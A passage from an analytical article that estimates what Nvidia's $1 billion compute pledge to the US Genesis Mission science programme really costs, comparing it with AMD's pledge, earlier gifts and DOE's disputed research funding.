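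- Of the $60,000, $40,000 pays for Nvidia's own hardware, which costs Nvidia $12,000 to make. The other $20,000 goes to other suppliers.
- Each GPU needs two kilowatts, including cooling. At $1 million per megawatt per year, that comes to $2,000 a year.
- The GPU lasts five years and is busy 80% of the time, which gives 35,040 useful hours.

Over five years, each GPU costs Nvidia $12,000 + $20,000 + $10,000, or $42,000. Dividing by 35,040 hours gives about $1.20 per GPU-hour.

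| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $200 million | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $5.00 | 40 million | 4,600 |
| Large customer's price | $2.50 | 80 million | 9,100 |
| Nvidia's cost | $1.20 | 167 million | 19,000 |

If Nvidia valued its gift at the list price, scientists would get 40 million GPU-hours a year, which would cost Nvidia about $48 million a year to provide. The $1 billion pledge would therefore cost Nvidia about $240 million over five years.

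This probably understates the cost. It leaves out staff, interest, and the profit Nvidia pays to the cloud companies that rent it some of its computing. Lost sales are a bigger omission. When customers want more GPUs than Nvidia can make, each GPU it sets aside for scientists is one it can't sell for $40,000. Replacing the $12,000 with $40,000 raises the cost to $2 per GPU-hour, or $80 million a year, which is still only 40% of the announced value.

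Perlmutter, Berkeley's main supercomputer, has 7,168 older GPUs and can provide at most 63 million GPU-hours a year. Even the smallest amount in the table, 40 million hours on newer chips, might be about as useful to researchers as another Perlmutter, at least for AI work.

### How much this is for Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year, which ended in January 2026, was about $216 billion, or roughly $200 million every eight hours. The pledge of $200 million a year equals about 1.2% of the company's research and development spending for that year, which Nvidia put at $17.1 billion in a handout on its US operations (NVIDIA).

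AMD's pledge is half the size of Nvidia's but about three times as large relative to revenue. AMD took in about $35 billion in 2025, so its $500 million pledge is 1.4% of that year's revenue, compared with 0.5% for Nvidia's $1 billion. AMD may be spreading its pledge over a different number of years, which would change the comparison.

The pledge is still a large increase on Nvidia's earlier gifts to US science. The company promised $30 million in technology over two years to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing, data and AI models, according to Sumability's *U.S. Launches National AI Research Resource to Advance Innovation*. That gift was computing time on Nvidia's cloud service and business software, so its dollar value also depended on Nvidia's prices. The other large gift was the $77 million for open AI models, alongside $75 million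 from the National Science Foundation. MeriTalk reports that those models will first be used to find new materials and predict what proteins do.

Together the two gifts come to $107 million, so the new pledge is more than nine times as large at face value. But the older gifts had clearer terms. Each had a named recipient or programme and a stated purpose, and outsiders can check whether the Allen Institute for AI releases its models. The national laboratories were not the main recipients of either gift. In the pilot they were also donors, offering researchers time on machines including Summit.

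### The October awards and the December announcements

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) announced 12 second-phase Genesis Mission awards on October 8, the same day as the pledge. They total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Including these and six smaller awards announced that day, DOE counts 297 projects in the programme's first year.

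Nvidia says it collaborates on several of the second-phase projects, in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. DOE's list has a project in each of these fields:

| Field | Project | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Error correction designed around particular scientific uses | Harvard University |
| Fusion | A digital copy of the SPARC fusion device, for testing how to run it | Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
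| Accelerator design | A shared AI system that designs and runs particle accelerators | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| Microelectronics | Chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold | Fermilab |

If these are the projects Nvidia means, it is working with at least two national laboratories. But the $159 million comes from DOE, not from the pledge. Nvidia could count its engineers' time or any free computing towards the $1 billion, so that the pledge benefits a laboratory fairly directly, but it hasn't said that it will.

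Nvidia's December 2026 announcements, about the number of Genesis Mission projects and its advance in quantum error correction, are even less informative about the pledge. Neither is about a gift or payment, so neither shows that Nvidia has begun to deliver the $1 billion. The November plan with IBM and Fermilab would fit the pledge's quantum category better, especially if Nvidia provides the computers for free, but so far the three partners have only said what they intend to do.

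### The dispute over DOE's research money

Private pledges matter more when public money is short. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the head of the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". By late November, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the programme, and both chambers had rejected the White House's request of $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, though this sum and the $1.2 billion may not cover the same activities. DOE was running at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

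Some of the programme's money may have come at the expense of other science. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis". AIP reports that more than $250 million for the July awards came from DOE's own budget. DOE could presumably have spent at least some of that on other research, but that doesn't prove it took money from projects that were counting on it. Some of the winners may also be doing work that DOE would have funded anyway. Settling the question would require comparing what each research programme expected with what it received.

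The criticism extends beyond DOE. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the administration's research goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. Gil wants Congress to spend more on research and to write the Genesis Mission into law with bipartisan support, so that it can outlast the current administration.

Nvidia's pledge can't do much to replace lost research funding. A physics group that loses a grant needs money for salaries, travel and equipment, which computing credits don't cover. Credits are most useful to groups that already have people and data but lack computing. If DOE did cut ordinary grants to pay for AI projects, fewer scientists would be able to use the additional free computing.

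### Wider access, or more customers

The pledge could widen access to computing because most academic scientists have so little of it. If Nvidia divided 40 million GPU-hours a year equally among the Genesis Mission's 297 projects, each would get about 135,000, enough to keep 15 GPUs running all year. That is worth around $670,000 at list price. The largest of the July awards is $60 million, about a fifth of the total, so the other 277 projects average less than $900,000 each. For a typical team, the computing could be worth almost as much as the award.

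The pledge's value to scientists depends on whether they can get the GPUs. "Credits are not capacity," Constantin writes, because the donors sell the same machine time to customers who pay commercial rates. When all its GPUs are busy, a provider loses revenue if it turns away a paying customer but loses nothing by making credit holders wait. Nobody has explained how the companies will reserve computing for scientists. A fixed number of GPUs reserved for the consortium would be worth more than a larger sum in credits that researchers can use only when demand is low.

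The case that the pledge builds demand is also strong. All three uses involve actual or potential Nvidia customers. Universities buy GPUs, quantum companies need ordinary computers to control their machines, and cloud providers are among Nvidia's largest buyers. Free computing time would also increase the number of scientists whose programs depend on CUDA.

Support for cloud providers can return to Nvidia even faster. If Nvidia gives a provider $100 million and the provider spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets the money back. It has in effect given away chips that cost about $30 million to make, but it can report a $100 million commitment to science. If the provider was going to buy those chips anyway, the gift does cost Nvidia the full $100 million, because the provider can spend its own money on something else.

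The pledge would need to attract only a few customers to pay for itself. At an estimated cost of $48 million a year and a 70% margin, Nvidia would break even with about $69 million a year in extra sales. That is 0.03% of its revenue, or about 1,700 GPUs at $40,000 each. Selling one medium-sized university cluster a year might be enough.

The commercial motive gives Nvidia a reason to favour support that works only with its own products, though it doesn't make the computing less useful to the scientists who get it. The consortium has a reason to resist such support, since the laboratories want to keep several suppliers. AMD's $500 million helps them do that, because a laboratory that gets computing time from both companies can test its own programs on each company's chips before deciding which to buy.
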